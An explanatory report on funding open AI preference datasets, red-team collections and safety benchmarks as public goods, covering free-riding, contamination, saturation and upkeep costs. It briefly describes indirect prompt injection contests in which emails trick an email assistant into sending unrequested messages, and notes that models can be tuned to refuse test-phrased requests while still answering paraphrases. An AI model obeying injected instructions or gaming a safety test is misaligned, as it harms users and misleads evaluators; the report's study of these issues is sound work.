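# Funding open AI alignment datasets and evaluations as public goods

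## What open safety datasets and evaluations are, and why too few are paid for

Developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, need data to shape how those models behave and tests to check whether it worked. Government institutes that examine models, academics who study them, and firms deciding which one to buy need the same data and tests. Much of this material stays inside the companies that made it. Some of it is open, meaning that somebody paid for the work, put the result online and let anyone use it.

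An open dataset or test is close to a public good, which many people can use at once without using it up, and which the supplier cannot easily withhold from people who have not paid. Street lighting and basic scientific knowledge are the usual examples. Everyone who benefits from a public good has some reason to let others pay for it, which economists call free-riding, so public goods tend to get less money than they are worth to all their users combined. Funders in AI and other fields have tried remedies including grants, pooled industry money, prizes, payment after the fact, and binding promises to buy a product that does not exist yet.

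### Preference data, red-team collections and benchmarks

Preference data are records of which of several AI answers people judged best. A person reads a prompt and a few candidate answers, usually four at most, and picks one. With enough of these choices, a developer can train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would pick. The developer can then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

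Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a large open example. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes its 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 44% of them with a written explanation of the choice. Making the dataset took research as well as annotators. The team first surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models did. A choice between similar answers reveals little about the person choosing, so the team had a model write sets of four deliberately different answers for people to compare.

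A red-team collection is a set of recorded attempts to make a model misbehave, with the model's responses. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* and found that some write their prompts from scratch, while others adapt older sets or draw on people's real exchanges with chatbots. Whoever builds the set decides what counts as harm, so a model tested only on that set can pass and still fail in ways the builders didn't think to include.

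*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built through a public contest. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants wrote emails meant to trick a simulated email assistant into sending a message its user did not request. This kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Participants made 461,640 attempts using 208,095 distinct prompts, and each record shows which defence the attempt faced and how far it got.

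A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. AILuminate, run by the nonprofit MLCommons, tests whether a chatbot gives hazardous answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy, and specialised advice on health or law. A panel of AI models labels each answer as violating or not, and the grade depends on how the system's share of violating answers compares with that of a reference drawn from the best small open models (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). A system with twice the reference's share earns "Fair", and one with half or less earns "Very Good". "Excellent" requires that no more than 0.1% of the system's answers be violating.

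All three resources are used for safety evaluation, meaning any test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Preference data and red-team collections are also used for training.

### Who uses them

Developers can run AILuminate's practice items repeatedly while they tune a model, then submit the model for an official grade when they think it is ready. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page also recommends the benchmark to buyers comparing models and to risk managers who want an independent baseline. Government institutes use red-team records to improve their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receives attack data from a large public contest for this purpose. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that such contests can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt.

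Academics and small teams mostly build on what others have released. The reward models in *mR3* (2025), for example, were trained partly on votes that visitors cast on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and partly on HelpSteer3, an open set of about 40,000 comparisons in 13 languages. The small safety filter in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) draws on more than a dozen public safety datasets and takes its list of hazards from AILuminate. The makers of those datasets lost nothing from this reuse, but they weren't paid for it either.

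People who build safety benchmarks may not know whether anyone uses them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five such people. One had posted a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but still did not know whether any developer had adopted it. The interviewees who worked in industry said they based their own decisions on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and did not use published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they point to a practical difficulty in paying benchmark makers in proportion to use, since a free download leaves little trace of what the user did with it.

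### Degrees of openness

A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. For example, a thousand laboratories can train on the Community Alignment dataset without using it up. A good is non-excludable if its supplier cannot readily stop people who have not paid from using it. A public good has both properties, and a private good, such as a sandwich, has neither. A common good, such as ocean fish, is rival but non-excludable. A club good, such as an academic journal behind a subscription, is non-rival but excludable.

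Data are excludable until their makers publish them, and makers often publish only part of a resource. This happened with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers published their testing software and 95 of the successful attacks. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they gave the British and American government institutes everything.

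| Resource | Who can use it | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Anyone | Public |
| LLMail-Inject, full set | Anyone | Public |
| AILuminate, 1,200 sample prompts | Anyone who credits the source (a CC BY 4.0 licence) | Public |
| AILuminate, full set of 12,000 practice prompts | Those who ask and accept MLCommons' licence | Club |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attack records | 95 attacks: anyone. The rest: participating developers (in part) and two government institutes (in full) | Mostly club |
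| AILuminate, 12,000 official prompts | Nobody outside sees them; developers can submit a system for grading | Club |

MLCommons keeps the official AILuminate prompts unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them. A model trained on the prompts can score well without being any safer, a problem researchers call contamination. Benchmarks are therefore only imperfectly non-rival, because reading the items leaves them just as useful to others but training on them does not. MLCommons publishes its results for English and French, and buyers can consult them for free, so the results are a public good even though the prompts are a club good.

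Secrecy also avoids posting attacks online that still work against products on the market, which would be dangerous. The 95 published attacks had failed to transfer to any closed model. Secrecy gives developers a reason to sponsor the Arena too, because a sponsor gets records of how people broke its own models, which it could not get by waiting for somebody else to pay. Interest has held up so far. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has rerun the contest several times, and Reflection is co-sponsoring a related public challenge with other developers.

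Letting one more researcher use a dataset costs its owner almost nothing, so refusing access loses the benefit of that use and saves almost no money. *CAPO* (2025), which presents a method for training models on preferences in many languages, reports that several projects had created multilingual preference data but none had released any. It instead used translators' corrections of machine translations, treating each corrected version as the preferred answer. The French government runs *compar:IA* (2026), a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. It releases the conversations, votes and reactions under open licences, on the grounds that such data are scarce and mostly private in languages other than English.

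### Why voluntary payment falls short

Under the standard rule, which the economist Paul Samuelson gave in 1954, funders should keep spending on a public good such as an open benchmark until its users' marginal benefits, added together, equal the marginal cost. A user's marginal benefit here is what that user gains from one more dollar of funding. The benefits are summed because every user enjoys the same improvement, whereas only the person who eats a sandwich benefits from it.

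Suppose that each of ten developers gets a benefit worth v · ln F from a benchmark with a budget of F dollars, where v is $1 million and ln is the natural logarithm. This formula gives diminishing returns, since each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, about $690,000 per developer. One more dollar of funding is worth v/F to each developer.

A developer deciding alone will add a dollar only while v/F is greater than 1. Giving therefore stops when the total reaches v, or $1 million, no matter who gave it. If one developer has given the whole million, the other nine have no reason to add anything. Samuelson's condition for the right amount sums the ten marginal benefits and sets 10v/F equal to 1. This gives F = 10v, or $10 million, which is ten times what voluntary giving provides.

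The missing $9 million would have brought the ten developers extra benefits of 10v · ln 10, about $23 million, so together they forgo a net gain of about $14 million. Each would be better off under a deal in which all ten paid $1 million. But if nine have already paid, the tenth developer's payment would raise the fund from $9 million to $10 million, which is worth only v · ln(10/9), about $105,000, to that developer. Even after agreeing to the deal, it would be about $895,000 better off keeping its money, and each of the other nine has the same incentive.

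The shortfall grows with the number of beneficiaries. With a hundred such developers, the optimum rises to $100 million while voluntary giving stays at $1 million. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proves the general result for selfish donors who benefit less from each extra dollar as funding grows. It also shows that when donors differ, only the one who most values the next dollar influences the total. If one of the ten developers had a v of $3 million and the rest kept theirs at $1 million, that developer would pay $3 million, the others would pay nothing, and the optimum would be $12 million. A large company that releases a dataset at its own expense may be in a similar position. Matching every donation at a fixed rate raises the total but doesn't close the gap, so the paper proposes quadratic funding, a formula whose subsidy grows with the number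 of donors.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, reach the same conclusion from the supplier's side. A good benchmark informs many people who never pay its producer, so the producer captures only a fraction, α, of the benchmark's value. The producer invests until α times the marginal social value equals the marginal cost, which is too little whenever α is less than one. In the example of the ten developers, a producer that could charge for a tenth of the value would spend $1 million, the same as voluntary giving supplies, and one that could charge for half would spend $5 million. The argument shows that producers invest too little, but the size of the shortfall depends on α in practice. Holding back items, as MLCommons does, is one way to raise α.

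Laboratory experiments suggest that people are less selfish than this theory assumes, at least at first. In a typical public-goods game, each of four players gets 20 tokens and chooses how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token in the pot returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. A selfish player gives nothing, but if all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. Players usually start by giving around half their tokens. Over ten or so rounds, contributions fall, often to a small fraction but seldom to zero. A common explanation is that many people are willing to give if others do, and cut back when they see others giving less. Contributions hold up better when players can talk to one another or fine those who give little.

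Most of these players are students with small sums at stake, and it is unclear how far the results apply to companies. If they do apply, they are more encouraging for a one-time collection than for a benchmark that needs money every year.

### How far AI safety is a global public good

Several international bodies have applied the idea of public goods on a much larger scale. In 2024 a group of scientists meeting in Venice treated technical safety measures as global public goods, the Manhattan Declaration treated scientific understanding of AI the same way, and a United Nations advisory body extended the idea to institutions and infrastructure. This puts them in the same category as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease.

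The Oxford-led paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) accepts the core economic argument that markets may supply too little safety, because a company bears the full cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit. It also finds that the label "public good" fits some parts of AI safety better than others. Knowledge from safety research and open testing tools can spread without losing value, but the computing power, research money and skilled people that produce them are rival and excludable.

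Several of their reservations concern the label's political effects. If safety is treated as everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most capable systems may find it easier to avoid their own. Poorer countries may see the label as a demand to accept rules written elsewhere and to slow their own use of AI. Companies may invest less in making advances if they expect to have to share them all. Some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives competing states a reason not to share it.

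These worries are weaker for datasets and benchmarks than for AI safety as a whole. Blomquist and colleagues themselves count testing protocols as work that can be separated from advances in capability, except for evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning. Preference data are a harder case, because comparisons that teach a model to be safe can also make it a more attractive product. The worry about accountability does apply directly to funding, because developers have less reason to buy their own tests if taxpayers buy them. However, the public-good argument determines only how much money a resource should get, not who should pay, and a levy on developers could meet Samuelson's condition as well as a general tax could.

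The same paper distinguishes goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the weakest contributor, or on the best single attempt. A benchmark for a given hazard looks closest to the last kind, because one excellent test can serve every user and ten poor ones can't replace it. Covering many languages and hazards depends more on the sum of everyone's efforts.

### Push, pull and three tests

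A funder also has to decide when to pay. Push funding, such as a grant, is paid before the work exists, so the funder bears the risk of failure. Pull funding, such as a prize, is promised in advance but paid only if somebody delivers the result, so the team bears the risk. Suppose a benchmark costs $1 million to build and has an even chance of proving useful. A prize would have to be at least $2 million for the team to expect to break even, and at $2 million the funder's expected cost is the same as for a $1 million grant. With a prize, the funder has to be able to recognise success but doesn't have to know beforehand which team is good. The team, however, needs savings or a lender and has to trust the funder to pay.

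Push and pull are both ways of spending a sponsor's money, so both require a sponsor to begin with. Any mechanism therefore has to address free-riding, either by getting those who benefit to pay or by otherwise raising total funding towards what the resource is worth to all of them. In the example above, that means raising funding from $1 million towards $10 million.

Funding should also be judged by the quality of the benchmarks it produces rather than their number, because safety benchmarks are already plentiful. The catalogue *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) shows that the same familiar metric name often has incompatible definitions and that upkeep is uneven. It treats a benchmark as "a maintenance commitment" as well as a set of tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a literature review, concludes that current benchmarks are an incomplete and unreliable basis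 for judging whether a system is safe to deploy. Well-maintained tests that measure what they are supposed to measure are scarce. A mechanism that pays for more datasets of the existing sort could raise spending a great deal without reducing that shortage.

The remaining test is resistance to capture, which happens when a funder or a tested company steers what is measured, published or rewarded in its own favour. One of the benchmark makers who spoke to Li and colleagues thought that corporations often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Another hoped that benchmarks could be used to hold developers to account independently of the developers' own work. Which of them is right about a given benchmark may depend heavily on who paid for it. Developers are the obvious funders because they use benchmarks directly and can afford them, but they also make the models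 being tested.

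## Why published benchmarks lose value and need continuing money

Real benchmarks lose value over time, unlike the one in the earlier example, which ten developers pay for once and benefit from indefinitely. Models train on the test items, developers tune their systems to the format, and the leading models end up with nearly the same score. The harms the test should detect also change, and the software that runs it stops working. A sponsor who pays only for the first edition may get no more than a year or two of good measurement.

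### Contamination and tuning to the test

Developers train models on text from the web, so a test posted online tends to end up in the training data. Filters catch exact copies more easily than paraphrases, translations or discussions of the answers. One benchmark maker told Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, and he estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset he publishes.

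OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an older set of programming tasks, in August 2024 and recommended replacing it about eighteen months later. By then, developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched leading models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. A skilled programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score no higher than the mid-80s, while a model that remembered the published solutions could exceed that.

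A developer who knows a test's topics, format and scoring rule can also tune a model to it without seeing the items, by writing thousands of similar prompts and training on those. This is harmless, even desirable, when the model becomes safer in general. But a model can also learn to refuse requests phrased the way the test phrases them while still answering the same requests in other words, so that its score rises faster than its safety. Another of Li and colleagues' interviewees cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

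### Saturation

A benchmark can also stop working without any cheating. If every leading model passes 97% of a test, the test can no longer rank them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured this saturation in 60 text benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar abilities. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which they count as high saturation.

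That headline figure depends on how Akhtar and colleagues counted test items. They replaced the number of items with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85% on a test of 400 items. With all 400 items counted, as is usual, the standard error of the gap is 2.3 percentage points and the index is about 0.01, or low saturation. With the square root, 20, the standard error is 10.4 points and the index is 0.79, or high saturation. When the team recalculated with full item counts, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed, though, so the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

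In those comparisons, larger and newer tests held up better. Age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included other properties, such as format and language. On the team's measure, 55% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, against 43% of those less than two years old. That difference is not statistically significant, and the 43% is more worrying for a funder because it suggests that many benchmarks lose much of their use within two years. Tests written by experts held up better than crowdsourced tests of similar age.

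Saturation can be good news. If all leading models pass a valid test of whether they help with self-harm, developers may have solved the problem it measures. The test is still worth running to check new models, but buyers can no longer use it to choose among the leading ones.

### Changing harms and failing software

Some benchmarks lose value for reasons unrelated to AI progress. One benchmark maker told Li and colleagues about the recent spread of bad advice on drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older test of health misinformation would miss. Another described his work as "playing catch up" with online communities that keep finding ways around safeguards. Sometimes what counts as harmful changes, as when a neutral word becomes a slur. Researchers call this concept shift, and keeping the test items secret does not prevent it.

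The code that runs a benchmark can also stop working, or may never have worked properly. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks released between late 2022 and late 2024, covering prompt injection, hallucination and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. For each benchmark, two researchers separately spent up to four hours trying to run the code, and the team counted the better result. Only 39% ran without modification, and newer benchmarks did no better than older ones. The code often failed because other software it relied on had been updated. Users then make their own repairs, so two papers may report scores on the same benchmark that come from slightly different tests.

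Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks whose code ran as supplied received more citations, which gives authors some incentive to supply working code. Benchmarks with better coding standards or easier maintenance did not receive more citations. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that authors earn more academic credit for a benchmark that works at launch than for one that is easy to maintain.

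### A model of decay

Esposito and Zhang combine several of these processes in a model of what a score is worth:

score = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the system's true quality, which could mean its safety. The bias ξ is any predictable gap between quality and score, such as the advantage of having trained on the benchmark's items. The last term is random noise, ε, divided by the benchmark's validity, B, so halving the validity doubles the typical size of the noise.

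Validity is the sum of what the individual items contribute:

B = Σ ω · φ(θ − c) · (1 − z)

Each item has a weight ω, a difficulty θ and an exposure z, which runs from 0 for an unknown item to 1 for one that training or tuning has made useless. The capability of the leading models is c. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals capability, because an item that every model passes, or every model fails, cannot distinguish between them. In a safety test, θ could be how hard an attack is to resist, and c how well the leading models resist attacks.

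Suppose a suite has 100 items, each with a weight of 1, that φ(x) = 2^(−x²), and that the noise at launch has a standard deviation of one point. An item at the frontier then contributes 1, an item one step away contributes 0.5, and an item two steps away contributes about 0.06.

| | Launch (c = 2) | Later (c = 3) | Later still (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 items of difficulty 1 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
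| 30 items of difficulty 2 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 items of difficulty 3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 items of difficulty 4 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Total before exposure | 60.6 | 42.5 | 22.0 |
| Exposure of every item | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Validity, B | 60.6 | 34.0 | 11.0 |
| Noise in a score | 1.0 point | 1.8 points | 5.5 points |

At launch, a three-point difference between two systems probably reflects a real difference in quality. By the last column, noise hides such a difference, even though the test hasn't changed. The hardest 30 items then account for about 90% of the remaining validity. There is also the bias ξ, which adding more items of the same kind would not average out.

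To restore the original validity at that stage, the suite's owner needs about 50 new, unexposed items of difficulty 4. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer people are able to write it. If an item costs $1,000 times the square of its difficulty, the original suite cost $500,000 and the 50 replacements cost $800,000. If every item costs $5,000, the original suite still cost $500,000 but the replacements cost $250,000. Renewal needs continuing money under either assumption, but the prediction of an ever-growing bill depends on Esposito and Zhang's. In either case, a private producer will spend too little on renewal for the same reason as on the first edition.

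The evidence for steeply rising costs comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to help train and evaluate AI. Its records cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after controlling for field, credentials and experience.

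The company has an interest in this conclusion. Its web page for Esposito and Zhang's paper lists Mark Esposito as micro1's chief economist, but the working paper's title page gives no affiliation for either author. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper whose first author is micro1's chief executive, argues that AI will keep needing the kind of human judgement that micro1 sells. This does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to be careful with the wage data, which show that harder tasks paid more on one platform. The data do not track how the cost of a useful test item changes as models improve, and AI could take over part of the work.

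### How well authors maintain safety benchmarks

Most safety benchmarks test models on a fixed set of data, and benchmarks of this kind lose value fastest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 89% of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed use fixed data. It also found that 81% cover only risks that researchers already know well, and that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which count a rude answer and a dangerous one as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with more than the judgement of their creators or a model.

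The reviewers searched major AI conferences and a preprint library for safety-related keywords, then read benchmarks in batches until they found no new patterns. They reached that point at 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure. They divided the coding, and a second person checked each entry. This method is good for finding the common weaknesses but weaker for measuring how common they are, since the 210 benchmarks are not a random sample. The reviewers call the counts indicative.

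Li and colleagues' interviews with five benchmark developers suggest why so many tests stay fixed. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, because they said updating took time and money and they had no incentive to do it. One of the four had meant to keep improving his benchmark but gave up because he could not tell whether anybody used it. By contrast, the internal tests that the industry interviewees relied on change constantly.

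The five were not a random sample, because the researchers recruited mostly through their own professional networks and social media. Even in a random sample of five, finding four who do not update would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Four of the five worked in industry at the time, so the sample has especially few academics, who publish many of these benchmarks.

### Publishing items or procedures

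The decay from contamination suggests keeping items secret, and Esposito and Zhang recommend this for items still in use. In their model, a benchmark's validity next year is the part of this year's that survives plus whatever renewal adds:

B(next year) = (1 − δ) · B + A

Publishing live items increases their exposure and raises the rate of decay, δ, so a fully public benchmark decays quickly. Publishing procedures raises the renewal term, A, by making the operator more accountable. These procedures cover who governs the benchmark, how the operator chooses item writers and tests for contamination, and when it retires an item. Independence from the developers under test raises A in the same way. If the operator keeps both the items and the procedures secret, outsiders have little reason to trust the benchmark.

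These effects are assumptions of the model, and one is open to challenge. In the equations, publishing items has no benefit, although the paper accepts that it helps others reproduce results. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, and secret tests can contain many. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. In May 2026, a notice on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

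Publication might have exposed those errors sooner, but SWE-bench Verified gives reason to doubt it. Its tasks had been public for eighteen months when OpenAI found at least 16% of them faulty. The safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues could not run also had public code. Publication lets outsiders check a benchmark but doesn't give them the time or money to do it. In both the FrontierMath and SWE-bench cases, an organisation found large numbers of errors when it used its own resources for an audit.

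An operator can keep its live items secret and still get much of the benefit of scrutiny, if somebody pays for it. Independent auditors can inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. The operator can release a representative sample, as MLCommons does for AILuminate, and publish items in full once it retires them. These measures are weaker than letting anyone inspect the items, because the public has to trust the auditors. The operator also has to keep live items secret from the developers being tested. OpenAI, which commissioned 300 of FrontierMath's questions, can see all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

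Keeping a benchmark private may achieve little unless its items are also renewed. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise against relying on private test sets alone. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle whether privacy slows saturation. Even if none of the four had saturated, the evidence that privacy helps would have been weak, because there would be a 7% chance of that result if private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole sample. Their advice is still sound, because held-out items also become too easy as models improve. A safety benchmark therefore needs both private items, to slow contamination, and renewal, to deal with saturation and changing harms.

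### What building and upkeep cost

Building a large benchmark from scratch is expensive, though few makers publish their full costs. Nearly 1,000 specialists competed for a $500,000 prize pool to write Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, according to Epoch AI. The prizes come to $200 per question, not counting staff or checking. The exam tests academic knowledge, so a safety benchmark of the same size could cost more or less.

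The costs of upkeep are clearest for Inspect Evals, an open collection of evaluations in a common format. The UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute created it in 2024. It held more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and more than 90 by September. Government testers in Britain and the United States use it, as do independent researchers.

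In a 2025 funding request, Arcadia Impact valued its work on the collection since January, including some related projects, at about £110,000. It expected £53,000 from the British institute for September to November. It had asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. It estimated that the full team would cost £90,000 for the three months, or roughly £4,000 a year for each evaluation. Donors on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, covered the $50,000 shortfall. One of them wrote that a large funder ought to provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

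Most of this money goes on making repairs, reviewing contributed code and answering users. An update to a widely used software library stopped some evaluations from running, and such updates can also change results without anyone noticing. Users who did not trust an evaluation ran their own quality checks, so several organisations paid for the same work. Such duplication is typical of an underfunded public good, and its cost does not appear in anyone's budget for benchmarks.

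The extra money solved the problem only briefly. In May 2026, with more than 120 evaluations to look after, the project stopped accepting new evaluation code. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was no longer sustainable. Contributors now host and maintain their own evaluations, which the project lists in a public register. Generality Labs, the nonprofit that has taken over the collection, accepts code changes only from approved contributors, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. This arrangement lets the register grow cheaply, but it leaves upkeep to individual authors again, and four of the five authors whom Li and colleagues interviewed were not doing it.

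Running each new edition of a benchmark also costs money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, or close to $500 per model on each benchmark. To compare older models with new ones, the operator has to retest the older models on each new edition. Adding items to a benchmark slows saturation but raises the cost of running it proportionally.

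None of these figures includes the cost of writing replacement items for a safety test, which may well be the largest expense. The first renewal of the invented suite above would take 27 new items of difficulty 3, which would cost $243,000 at the steeper prices, about half as much as the original suite. More renewals would follow. A grant or prize that pays out in full at launch gives the makers no reason to maintain the test. A funder can instead hold back part of its money for repairs, audits and new items, and agree in advance when the operator should revise or retire the test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting such rules at the design stage.

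## Who makes open preference data and red-team collections

Companies have paid for most of the large open sets of human preferences. Universities have helped make most of the open red-team collections. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched two popular sharing sites and identified 107 red-team datasets and code repositories. Academics made 39 of them alone and 34 with companies, while companies alone made 19 and open-source communities made 15. The search covered only published work, so it provides little evidence of how much red-team material companies make for their own use.

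### How people produce the data

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data show the basic procedure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and on the freelance site Upwork. Each worker chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn. Workers picked the better answer in helpfulness conversations and the worse one in red-teaming conversations, which were meant to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and checked quality by reading samples of their writing.

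The process has since become more elaborate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built its third HelpSteer dataset. NVIDIA took real prompts from two open collections of chatbot conversations and generated answers with 17 models. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale and briefly explained their choice. NVIDIA kept the three judgements closest to each other, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely.

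To release the data for commercial use, NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's side of the older conversations with text from models whose licences allow such use. It also signed an agreement with Mistral to release the answers from two of Mistral's models.

Red-team collections need people willing to provoke a model, and those people need some protection. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 American crowdworkers. The workers chose topics they could tolerate and rated their own success after each conversation. A smaller group, paid at least $20 an hour, reviewed some transcripts and could preview them and skip any that looked too unpleasant. Before releasing the data, Anthropic removed text that looked like personal information.

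Universities can do something similar on a small scale. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes an exercise in which 48 master's students in Rome each spent two hours attacking a model. They worked mostly in Italian, which is underrepresented in most red-team collections.

Ganguli and colleagues estimated the crowdworkers' pay at $60,000 or more. Engineers' time and the cost of training and running the models raised the total at least tenfold. Each attack therefore cost about $1.50 in wages and at least $15 overall, so a sponsor who paid only the crowdworkers would cover at most a tenth of the cost.

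Wages can be much higher when a project needs specific kinds of people. Anthropic's main group of red-teamers earned roughly $15 an hour or more. Zhang and colleagues paid the annotators of Meta's Community Alignment dataset between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If each of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons took three minutes, annotators' wages alone came to between $330,000 and $1.05 million.

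### Companies, volunteers and universities

| Dataset | Contributors | Size | Who paid | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (2022) | US crowdworkers | About 169,000 comparisons | Anthropic | MIT licence |
| Anthropic red-team data (2022) | 324 US crowdworkers | 38,961 attacks | Anthropic | MIT licence |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | More than 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages, 461,292 quality ratings | Volunteers gave their time | Apache 2.0 licence |
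| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 crowdworkers | About 27,000 comparisons | Research grants | Free download |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | More than 6,400 annotators | 40,476 pairs of answers, several judgements each | NVIDIA | CC BY 4.0 licence |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 annotators | 233,319 comparisons | Meta | Free download |

The MIT, Apache and CC BY licences all allow commercial use, so a competitor can train on Anthropic's or NVIDIA's data without paying.

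The two company releases of 2025 both improve on HH. NVIDIA paid for expertise, and its dataset is more than four times as large as its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. Meta paid for a variety of languages and opinions. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study how opinions differ. With compar:IA, the French government has also become a supplier.

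Academic projects can collect information that a company might not need for its own product. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes recruiting English speakers from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Each rating is linked to an anonymised profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can study who prefers which responses. Zhang and colleagues considered PRISM the most diverse open dataset before they released their own. PRISM has about a sixth as many comparisons as HH.

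Volunteers created the OpenAssistant dataset. The organisers, a group around the nonprofit LAION, asked them to write both sides of a conversation with an imaginary assistant, then to label and rank one another's messages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that volunteers completed more than 625,000 of these tasks. At two minutes each and $15 an hour, the same work would have cost about $310,000.

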